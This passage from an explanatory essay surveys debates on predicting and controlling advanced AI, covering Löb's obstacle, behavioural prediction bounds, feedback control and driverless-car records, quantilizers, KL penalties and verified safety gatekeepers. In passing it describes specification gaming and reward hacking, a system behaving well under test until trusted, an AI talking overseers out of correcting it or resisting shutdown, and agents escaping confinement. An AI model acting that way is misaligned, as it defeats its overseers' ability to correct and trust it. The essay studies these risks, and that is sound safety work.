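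Researchers have found it hard to say exactly what would justify a designer's trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that an action meets its standards, and its successor will follow the same rule. To approve the successor without listing its actions, the machine must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the machine must therefore prove that whatever it proves itself is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can do this in general. The machine could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve one with weaker axioms still.

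MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Soares, notes that expected utility maximization, the standard model of rational choice, does not reflect Vinge's principle. An agent in this model compares its options by their average consequences, which in the model's simplest form would require the agent to know what a successor would do in every situation. Fallenstein and Soares thought formal proof was the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors, though they doubted that real agents would rely on it entirely.

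In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use probabilities instead of proofs, which avoids Löb's obstacle. They say one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. For people and AI, the test is whether the people who built a system would have reason to wish they had designed it differently.

Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If its rewards depend only on its outward behavior, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already fixed all its later responses has no unknown future decisions that it needs to trust. Their second theorem lets the agent decide one situation at a time, but it assumes that the agent never faces a coordination problem with its own other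 choices. They describe their results as mathematical sketches. For now, designers who approve a machine they cannot predict have to rely on informal reasons, as Deep Blue's programmers did.

### Success at the wrong thing

If a capable system has the right goal, its unexpected actions are harmless and often welcome, like a driver's shortcut to the airport. But the right goal has to include everything people care about along the way. Wanting to win is a complete goal for a chess engine because nothing on the board matters except the result. A driver who cared only about reaching the airport could run every red light. The passenger is calm about the unknown route because the driver presumably also wants to avoid hitting anyone, although neither of them has mentioned it.

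If the goal is wrong, the same reasoning leads to a confident prediction of disaster. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an online explainer, points out that people could predict that a misaligned superintelligence would achieve its goals but not how, so they would know they were going to lose without knowing which actions to block.

Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore believe that results are predictable and still be pessimistic. They argue in their book that AI companies grow their systems by training them and do not know how to choose what the systems end up pursuing. Suppose people are 99% sure that a system will achieve its goal but only 50% sure that the goal is one they would accept. If success at an acceptable goal is the only good outcome, its probability is about 49.5%. Making the system more capable might raise the 99% to 99.9%, but the probability of a good outcome would only rise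 to about 50%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the goal.

People may be able to predict some things about a system without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, someone finds a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for, because efficient power is useful for many purposes. Yampolskiy likewise thinks that a superintelligence could have any final goal, but that all sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue similar intermediate goals. Such predictions aren't reassuring, because a system with a harmful goal would also have a use for energy and a reason to stop people from switching it off.

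### Does knowing a goal already require prediction?

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the rules by which it scored positions. It is much less clear how anyone could know the goal of a system that learned from examples. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a 2023 contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argue that people cannot know it without first predicting what the system will do. They agree that nobody needs to predict every output, since having to do so would defeat the purpose of having the system. But people do have to predict whether its behavior will tend toward acceptable outcomes, and in their view, appealing to the system's goal just assumes the answer. They consider three accounts of what a goal, or "utility function", is.

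- *A goal is a summary of behavior.* Rabbits like carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. On this account, saying that a system does not want to hurt people means only that it tends not to hurt them, which is what people were trying to find out.
- *A goal is something the system learned in training.* A robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth may have learned to solve labyrinths, or it may have learned to prefer red ground. If it gets hold of red paint outside the labyrinth, it may start painting everything red.
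- *A goal is something engineers built in.* They grant that knowing such a goal would solve the problem. But they call built-in goals of the required kind a "technological fantasy", because engineers train the most promising systems to reduce an error score, and knowing the formula for that score is little help in predicting what the trained system will do.

The charge of circularity is weakest against the summary of behavior. A biologist who has watched many rabbits eat carrots can predict what an unfamiliar rabbit will do with one. This is ordinary induction from past behavior to future behavior, and its reliability depends on how much the new circumstances differ from the old ones.

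For learned goals, the obvious reply is that developers can run the system and see what it does, for example by giving the robot some red paint in a locked room. In *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a shorter version of the essay, Kuhn accepts this for chess programs but not for a system that might be dangerous to run at all. He adds that training on human feedback does not remove the difficulty, because developers still have to predict whether the feedback will carry over to situations it did not cover.

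A reader of the shorter version objected that people have never been certain of anything in advance, and that most alignment researchers gave up on guarantees of safety long ago. Kuhn answered that he was not only asking for certainty. He thought people should become more pessimistic about alignment, however pessimistic they already were, once they see that it depends on predicting a system's actions. Another reader pointed out that an unpredictable system is not necessarily unsafe, since that depends on how many of the possible systems are safe. Kuhn replied that not knowing a system's goal is itself a reason for caution.

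Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that anyone could prove a highly intelligent system safe. They reason that no intelligent system can be certain how its deliberation will turn out before it deliberates. If a simple method could predict whether a system would do harm, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and know the outcome of some of its deliberations in advance. They conclude that no such method exists.

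The argument works better for exact decisions than for limits on them. A system could know that it would never take some forbidden action, perhaps because it had no means to do so, and still have to deliberate about everything else.

They concede that the argument does not apply to predictions that are merely probable. For example, a person can be fairly sure, without thinking about it, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. But they argue that when human survival is at stake, probable safety is acceptable only if someone can prove how large the error might be. They also cite the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which they take to mean that anything controlling an AI system must have the same structure as the system, and so would be as hard to predict. That reading is too strong, because the theorem concerns how a regulator's responses depend on the state of the system it regulates.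 The regulator can be much simpler than that system, as a thermostat is simpler than a house.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that people who talk about goals still have to predict behavior. Yudkowsky's passenger also relies on a prediction about the driver. The disagreement is about whether the evidence for such predictions can ever be good enough.

### How far past behavior can take a prediction

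Three researchers at Google DeepMind have worked out part of the answer mathematically. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what observers can infer about an agent's choices in new surroundings if they know only how it behaved in old ones. Their main result depends on four assumptions:

1. The agent acts as if it had a model of causes and effects in the world.
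2. In the old surroundings, this model is correct about the effects of every decision. They call such an agent *grounded*.
3. The agent chooses whatever its model predicts will give the highest average score.
4. The observers know how the agent's outcomes score, and they have enough data to know what tends to follow each decision.

The new surroundings differ from the old in that one or more variables are fixed at known values. The observers want to rule out at least one decision, which gives them a safety guarantee if that decision is dangerous. Considering every model that fits the data, they compare the highest score the agent could expect from the decision with the lowest it could expect from an alternative. They can rule the decision out only if some alternative's lowest expected score is better than the decision's highest.

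Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, 40% of patients had a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment B helped all of those patients and treatment A helped half of them, so at that blood pressure B succeeded in 40% of all patients and A in 20%. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings their blood pressure to that level.

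The data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond at the new blood pressure. In the worst case for B, all of them would recover with A and none with B, so A would succeed in 80% of patients and B in 40%, a difference of 0.4. In the worst case for A, none of them would recover with A and all would with B, so A would succeed in 20% and B in 100%, a difference of 0.8. The AI may believe either of these or something in between, so the observers cannot rule out either treatment.

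In a simple case like this one, observers can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lead in the data is larger than the share of patients the data do not cover. Here B leads by 20 percentage points, and the data do not cover 60% of patients. If 90% of patients had already had the new blood pressure, and at that level B had succeeded in 80% of all patients and A in 20%, the observers could be sure that the AI would choose B, because even if A cured everyone in the remaining 10%, it would succeed in only 30% of all patients.

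Observers can predict more if they have watched the agent in several different settings. But Bellot and colleagues prove that observers cannot rule out any decision, whatever data they have, if they know that some variable will behave differently but have no idea how.

The medical AI has exactly the goal its observers think it has, and it made no mistakes in its old surroundings. They still cannot predict its choice because they do not know what it believes about cases that never came up. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, which also requires the driver to know the city. If the AI knew the true effects of both treatments on the new patients, the observers could be confident that it would choose the better one without knowing which that was. It is easy to predict that Stockfish will win because the rules of chess stay the same against a new opponent, but an AI system that moves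 from one hospital to another may face changes that its record doesn't cover.

The bounds also allow for every model that fits the data, however contrived, much as Arvan's argument allows for every function. They limit what observers can prove from behavior alone, so observers' best guess may be right far more often than the bounds suggest. Extra knowledge narrows the bounds. For example, observers can rule out some models if they know that a measured variable accounts for the link between blood pressure and recovery.

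The bounds are wider if the AI has the wrong goal. Suppose it is pursuing its own notion of health, and at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the doctors' measure are also healthy by the AI's. Treatment B could then be behind by as much as 0.64 in the AI's own estimate, and A by as much as 0.82. If the observers know nothing about how the AI's notion of health relates to theirs, either treatment could be behind by the full 1.0, and nothing in the AI's record helps them predict which one it will choose.

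## The view that unpredictable systems can be managed through feedback and experience

People who trust feedback and experience to manage unpredictable systems consider partial control enough. A system's record proves little about what it will do in new surroundings, but engineers seldom wait for proof before using it. They run it under limited conditions, watch what it does and correct it.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, took this position on the podcast *Silicon Valley Girl* in August 2026. Asked about the fear that nobody could control an AI system smarter than people, Ng answered that nobody can build an airplane that flies perfectly either, because the wind buffets it. Some early airplanes crashed and killed people, and engineers learned from the crashes until passengers could board without much fear. "No one can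 perfectly control AI," he said, according to the transcript in NetEase's *吴恩达最新播客* (2026), because its outputs are a little random. But he thinks engineers can extend its abilities carefully, in a controlled setting where they can measure what goes wrong. InternetUA's *Чи вийде ШІ з-під людського контролю* (2026) reports that he acknowledged past AI failures, some of them harmful, but did not think they made a loss of control inevitable.

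Wind is a poor analogy for an unforeseen solution, because it does not search for anything. But aviation has also faced kinds of failure that its engineers did not expect. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean and killed 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made changes to address every cause they could think of, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights, until the metal split. Repeated pressurizing had weakened it far sooner than the designers had calculated. The manufacturer redesigned the fuselage, and a later version of the Comet was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by 1958.

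So experience can correct a failure that nobody foresaw, even when the first attempt at a correction is wrong. In this case 56 people died, and the eventual correction worked because the investigators could reproduce the fault and build a better airplane afterwards.

### What feedback needs

A thermostat can keep a room at a chosen temperature without predicting the weather. Whether a cold front or an open window cools the room, the thermostat detects the drop in temperature and turns on the heating to reverse it. Engineers call this *feedback control*, in which a measured error triggers an action that reduces the error.

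The controller must learn of the error in time. Suppose the water in a shower is 4°C too cold, and every few seconds the bather turns the tap by exactly enough to cancel the error they feel. If the water responds at once, one turn is enough. If the water they feel is always one adjustment out of date, they keep turning the tap after it is already right, and the water keeps swinging between 4°C too cold and 4°C too hot. If it is two adjustments out of date, the swings grow, to 8°C too hot, then 16°C too cold, then 28°C too hot. A bather who corrected only a quarter of the error each time would reach the right temperature despite either delay. Small adjustments can therefore partly make up for slow information, which is a good argument for introducing a technology gradually.

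The error must also be reversible. Turning the heating back on will warm a cold room, but it will not mend a pipe that froze and burst overnight.

Finally, the controller must have a response that works. A thermostat connected only to a heater cannot cool a room during a heat wave. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated this limit in 1956 as the *law of requisite variety*. Suppose a machine can go wrong in 12 ways, its operator has 4 possible responses, and any one response leads to different results for different faults. The operator must then use at least one response for three or more faults, so there will be at least 3 different results. If only one result is acceptable, the operator cannot always achieve it. An unforeseen solution may be a fault for which nobody has prepared a response.

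The law's second assumption often fails, which helps engineers. A fuse has only one response, but it works for every kind of overload because cutting the current always makes the circuit safe. An off switch for an AI system would work the same way if turning the system off were always safe. Pilots of an airliner at cruising altitude need many different responses because the plane, unlike an elevator, cannot stop wherever it is.

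### Resilience and gradual adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar ideas to society in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy over decades while people and organizations remain in control.

They doubt that anyone can reliably identify the risks of AI before people use it, so they recommend *resilience*, which means preparing to limit harms that nobody can foresee in detail. Examples include early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of accidents, and better defenses for the computers and infrastructure that attackers might target. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, contrasts this approach with "the false comfort of prediction".

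Much of the protection they expect comes from slow adoption. They argue that an organization will trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. In their example, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone let it run a factory. Driverless cars developed in a similar way. Better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions, and the data from those drives improved the technology further. This process took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing, whereas AlphaZero went through a comparable loop in a few hours by playing against itself.

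Narayanan and Kapoor prefer monitoring that alerts people to unusual behavior, permissions limited to what a task requires, automatic stops, and reversible actions. They do not want a person to approve every action, because they think the person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. The measures they prefer help meet the conditions for feedback. For instance, monitoring shortens the delay, and an automatic stop is a single response that suits many faults.

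One of their examples also shows the danger of late feedback. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly relied on doctors who had already recognized the disease. Experience revealed this fault, but only after hospitals had started using the tool on patients.

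*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because a slow start does not guarantee that later changes will be small enough to correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control also depends on forecasts. They doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, and they predict that it will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, a system might talk its overseers out of correcting it. A system that could recognize a test might also behave well on minor tasks until someone trusted it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it.

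### Driverless cars

Data from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, show how well this method has worked for one AI system. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in about 183 crashes that caused injury, compared with an estimated 1,024 for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the figures were about 3 and 58, a reduction of 95%.

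The human figures are estimates. Waymo's researchers increased the injury figure to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But an independent check on an earlier period supports the same conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles that met its own standard for what the police would normally record.

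It is less clear how much safer the cars are still becoming. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* gives a 73% reduction in injury crashes after about 22 million miles. The figure was 82% in both an earlier Waymo release and Waymo's June 2026 update, and it has not changed since. Over the same three releases, the reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% to 94% and then 95%, but so few of these crashes happen that the change could be chance. The comparisons also cover different cities. The figures show that Waymo kept its safety advantage as it expanded, although nobody could have predicted how its cars would handle every junction.

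Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its cars have had problems. On November 5, 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

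Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the rides had been available, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

This is feedback control that includes a regulator. The errors were visible, the regulator acted within six days, and its response worked without anyone first finding out why the cars had made the mistake. But Potter notes that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year, so the first had not been enough.

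When one person misreads a road closure, the next driver may still read it correctly, but cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake. In this incident, three of Waymo's cars entered the closure. Shared software also has an advantage, because a correction can reach every car in the fleet.

### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy thinks learning from mistakes will eventually fail because some mistakes allow no second attempt. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares lasting control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine". Someone whose account is hacked can get a new password and credit card, but with superintelligence, he argues, people would have to write the most complex software ever made, get it right on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

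In an interview with The Great Simplification (2026) that September, he said that isolating a system and limiting who can interact with it makes it safer, but only temporarily. He also criticized the idea of testing a system in safe conditions before deciding whether to release it, as developers used to do, because he thinks a sufficiently capable system could escape during the test. He mentioned the OpenAI agents that had broken out of confinement earlier that year. If he is right, the controlled setting that Ng relies on would itself be dangerous.

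The comparison with perpetual motion machines is not a proof, because physicists reject those machines on the basis of well-tested laws about energy, and no comparable law implies that every complex system must eventually fail beyond repair. Software always has bugs, but most are survivable. Fridman raised this point, saying that an unintended action is very different from one that kills billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that today's systems do limited damage only because their capabilities are limited, and that the damage will grow with those capabilities.

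*Designing for perpetual control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experience might not help because a machine that keeps learning keeps changing itself, and perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible changes that would keep it running are safe for people. Years of good behavior would then be a record of earlier versions of the machine, whereas an airplane keeps the same design from one flight to the next. But developers can choose how much a system changes before they test it again, at least while they still control its updates.

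### The arithmetic of a century

Suppose that every year brings a 1% chance of a failure from which humanity could never recover, and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through a century is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.366

or about 37%. The chance of getting through five centuries is less than 1%. For a 99% chance of getting through one century, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Any fixed yearly risk, however small, makes failure almost certain in the end. That is the best mathematical support for Yampolskiy's comparison.

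The 1% is only an illustration. Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). That is about one in a billion per year. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such figures because nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model from which to calculate them.

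Those who rely on experience can reply that the yearly risk need not stay fixed. It matters a great deal whether people learn faster than the danger grows:

| Yearly risk of irreversible failure | Chance of getting through a century |
|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% |
| 1% at first, then a tenth lower each year | 90% |
| 1% at first, then 3% higher each year (1.03%, 1.06% and so on) | 0.2% |

If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the yearly risks over all future years add up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The chance of never having an irreversible failure is then also about 90%. So software with bugs can still be safe in the long run, as long as the yearly risks shrink fast enough that their total stays small. Yampolskiy would expect the risk to rise instead, because he thinks AI systems will keep improving and modifying themselves.

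Aviation became safer because people could study each disaster afterward. Nobody could study an irreversible failure of the kind Yampolskiy fears, so people would have to learn from smaller failures with the same causes. They would learn very little from the absence of a disaster, since even a century without one would show, at 95% confidence, only that the average yearly risk had been below about 3%. By comparison, Waymo has around 183 injury crashes to learn from, along with incidents such as the one on Route 101.

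### Which failures allow a second attempt

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on Fridman's podcast into their premises. One comparison is between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. LeCun describes the contest between new technologies and defenses as a cat-and-mouse game, not a single event. The analysis found that both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about, among other things, how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

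Feedback suits failures that are visible, limited in scale and survivable, such as a car crash or a faulty medical tool that doctors can stop using. Yampolskiy's argument applies to a system that could prevent people from correcting it or kill them all, because they would have no chance to use what they learned from the first serious failure. Some cases fall between these two. A company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, even if the harm they do is survivable. Social media companies can change their algorithms at any time, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers still dispute which harms the algorithms cause. Without agreement on the cause, a reversible harm can last for years.

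Operators can also limit the damage a failure does before anyone corrects it. If a company tries new driving software on a hundred cars for a month before installing it on every car in the country, an unforeseen fault can affect at most a hundred cars during that month, rather than all of them at once.

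## The view that predictable AI can be built

Testing new driving software on a hundred cars limits the harm from an unforeseen fault but still puts the people in those cars at risk. Some researchers want to build AI systems that people can vouch for before anyone uses them. Some of their designs limit how far a system may depart from what a trusted person would do. Others check the system's outputs before they affect the world, prevent the system from acting at all, or change what it learns from.

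### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 conference. It needs a trusted source of actions, such as a record of how skilled people do a job, and a score that estimates how well each action serves the goal. The score may leave out things people care about. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a system tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If causing a crash were the most profitable plan, a system that always took the highest-scoring action would cause one.

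A quantilizer chooses differently:

1. List the actions the source might take, with the probability of each.
2. Rank them by score.
3. Starting from the top, keep actions until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the source's probabilities.

If *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates the source. As *q* shrinks toward zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the source might take.

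The last step makes each surviving action 1/*q* times as likely as it was for the source, and the quantilizer never takes the others. No harmful action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely, which gives Taylor's bound:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the source

To use the bound, people need good reason to think that the source rarely takes harmful actions, but they do not need to know which actions are harmful. The bound therefore limits the probability of a harm that nobody has imagined, which weakens premise 3 of the argument. It does not give full control unless the source would never do anything harmful.

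The same factor limits good surprises. Suppose the source does a certain harmful thing once in a million times and makes a certain brilliant move once in 10,000.

| *q* | Highest possible chance of the harm | Highest possible chance of the brilliant move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | certain |

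AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play Move 37, so a quantilizer built on human play with *q* = 0.01 would have played this brilliant move at most 1% of the time.

The tradeoff is less even than the table suggests, because the factor applies only to actions that score well. A clumsy accident that spoils the job scores badly, so the quantilizer drops it. The harms that become more likely are shortcuts that raise the score. Much of the benefit also remains, since someone who wants letters as good as the best 1% of a skilled clerk's letters loses almost nothing. The people who lose out are those who want letters the clerk would hardly ever write.

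### Where the bound gives way

A quantilizer that makes many decisions in a row can drift far from its source. If it picks each step of a plan separately with *q* = 0.01, a three-step plan can become 100³, or a million, times as likely as for the source. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Designers can bring the factor back to 100 by having the system choose whole plans instead, but then any brilliant plan must be one that the source would produce from start to finish.

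*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It then raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. It also warns that continuing to adjust *q* seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

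Another problem is that an AI system designed to seek only a good enough score could get one by creating another system that maximizes the score. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre for the source it draws its actions from. *Embedded Agency* counters that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds a new agent. The risk probably depends on the job, since a software engineer might write an optimization program every week and a nurse hardly ever would.

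Taylor's bound also assumes that the score errs in only one direction. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee can fail if the score greatly underestimates some actions. For example, a hospital's staff might do some very good and some very bad things that the score doesn't measure, and whose effects balance out. A quantilizer that selects by score could keep the bad ones and drop the good ones.

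Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose scoring rules were deliberately flawed. In each task, a system trained only to maximize the score showed *specification gaming*, meaning it did what the task literally specified but defeated its purpose. A car that scored points for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. A hopping robot that scored points for leaning forward fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

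The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 recorded human games per task and beat the maximizers at all three tasks. The hopping robot did substantially better at *q* = 0.01 than plain imitation of the same players, but the car and the pinball player did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over maximizing a bad score, but they give only weak evidence that quantilizing improves on copying people.

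Developers of language models already use a method similar to the quantilizer. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model writes *N* answers and a scoring program picks the one it scores highest. This can make no answer more than *N* times as likely as it was for the model alone, so *N* corresponds to 1/*q*. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), researchers saw real performance first rise and then fall as *N* grew, because the highest-scoring answers increasingly exploited flaws in the scoring. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that this happens whenever *N* is large enough. In practice, then, adjusting *N* has much the same effect that *Embedded Agency* warns about.

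### When the trusted source is itself a model

A trusted person can't supply probabilities for every action in every situation, so designers train a model to imitate the person instead. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the protection then fails where people need it most.

Suppose the person would never take some drastic action. An imitator trained only on the person's record cannot rule the action out in a situation unlike any in the record, so it might give the action a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could then take the action 10% of the time. This is 100 times the imitator's probability, the most the bound allows, but the bound does not limit the increase relative to the person, whose probability of taking the action is zero.

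Cohen and colleagues study a different restriction, which AI companies use when they train a language model to earn rewards. The training penalizes the model for departing from a "base" model that only predicts text. The penalty depends on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much evidence an observer would expect to gather that the actions came from the new model and not the base. Cohen and colleagues proved that when something unprecedented but easy to describe happens, a system can earn nearly the maximum reward with only a small KL divergence. The limit on that divergence does not depend on how much the base model has learned. With more data, the simplest unprecedented events become more complicated, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with driverless cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

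The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that no computer could run. To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral with rewards and a KL penalty. They found that the base model tended not to rule out simple behaviors and that the trained system exploited this. They called the result bad but not catastrophic.

One proposed remedy is to change the rule to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An AI that imitates a person would then ask for help whenever it was unsure what the person would do, instead of spreading its guesses over many actions. The known version of such an imitator needs too much computation to build, so nobody has been able to test it. It would also ask for help most often in new situations, where people hope for unforeseen solutions.

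### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put the restriction outside the AI system. The system may be as hard to understand as any neural network, because its outputs take effect only after they have passed a separate check. The check has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what the modelers are unsure about.
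- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the specification holds in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

One proposed example is a system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification excludes sequences that could help produce pathogens, and the verifier approves a sequence only if the risk is below a cautious threshold. The known limits on general checkers don't rule out such a system, because the verifier may reject any sequence it can't certify.

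Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the American bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Bridges are a favorable example, though, since the forces on a bridge are much easier to write down than the effects of a conversation.

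The obvious weakness of this approach is that a proof about a wrong world model guarantees nothing about the real world, which may be too complex for anyone to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to this objection.

Proponents of this view would include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.999ⁿ. This accounts for possible errors in the model, but the guarantee weakens quickly as plans get longer, from about 90% for 100 steps to about 37% for 1,000.

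Proponents of this view also argue that an AI system would need an accurate model of the world to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing. A burglar can get in by knowing about one unlocked window, though the owner has to know about all of them to keep him out. Similarly, a system could understand enough to do harm even if nobody could write a model that covers every way of doing it.

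Proponents' last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and explicit assumptions are easier for a regulator to challenge, but they can still be wrong.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behavior may have to give up either accuracy or clarity. They suggest describing a set of things each person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. A driverless car would then have to be safe whether a pedestrian waited or crossed. A wider set makes the guarantee more reliable but also makes the verifier reject more useful actions, and a car that had to be safe whatever any pedestrian did could hardly drive at all.

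The specification can also fail. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define "harmful" and predict what people will do with the advice. If designers use a simpler measure, a capable system may find actions that satisfy it and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend starting with limited properties, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials or that a chip has a remote off switch.

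### What verifiers can do so far

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024 through a program called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan included paying a team to develop specialized AI that could use the verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had dropped that part because ordinary AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

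His successor, Ammann, puts the money moved to the tools themselves at £18 million in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. The original plan had also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". Ammann writes that timely international consensus on this has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

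Engineers have so far made more progress with checks on software than with models of the wider world. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof that the boundary around an AI agent lets through only what a stated policy permits, whatever the AI model attempts. People can therefore guarantee a limit on the model's actions without predicting them or trusting how developers trained the model.

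People still have to trust other things, including the policy, the proof-checking software, and the assumption that every effect on the outside world passes through the boundary. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes a similar point about safety proofs in general. The checker must accept only valid proofs, and the model in the proof must match the system people use.

Cryptography can show an outsider that an AI agent's action met a given policy. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent attaches a short certificate to each proposed action, and a verifier can check it without trusting the agent or repeating its calculations. But the certificate does not prove that the policy was wise. If a policy lets an agent send any email under a certain length, every certificate could be valid while the agent defrauded the recipients.

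### Scientist AI

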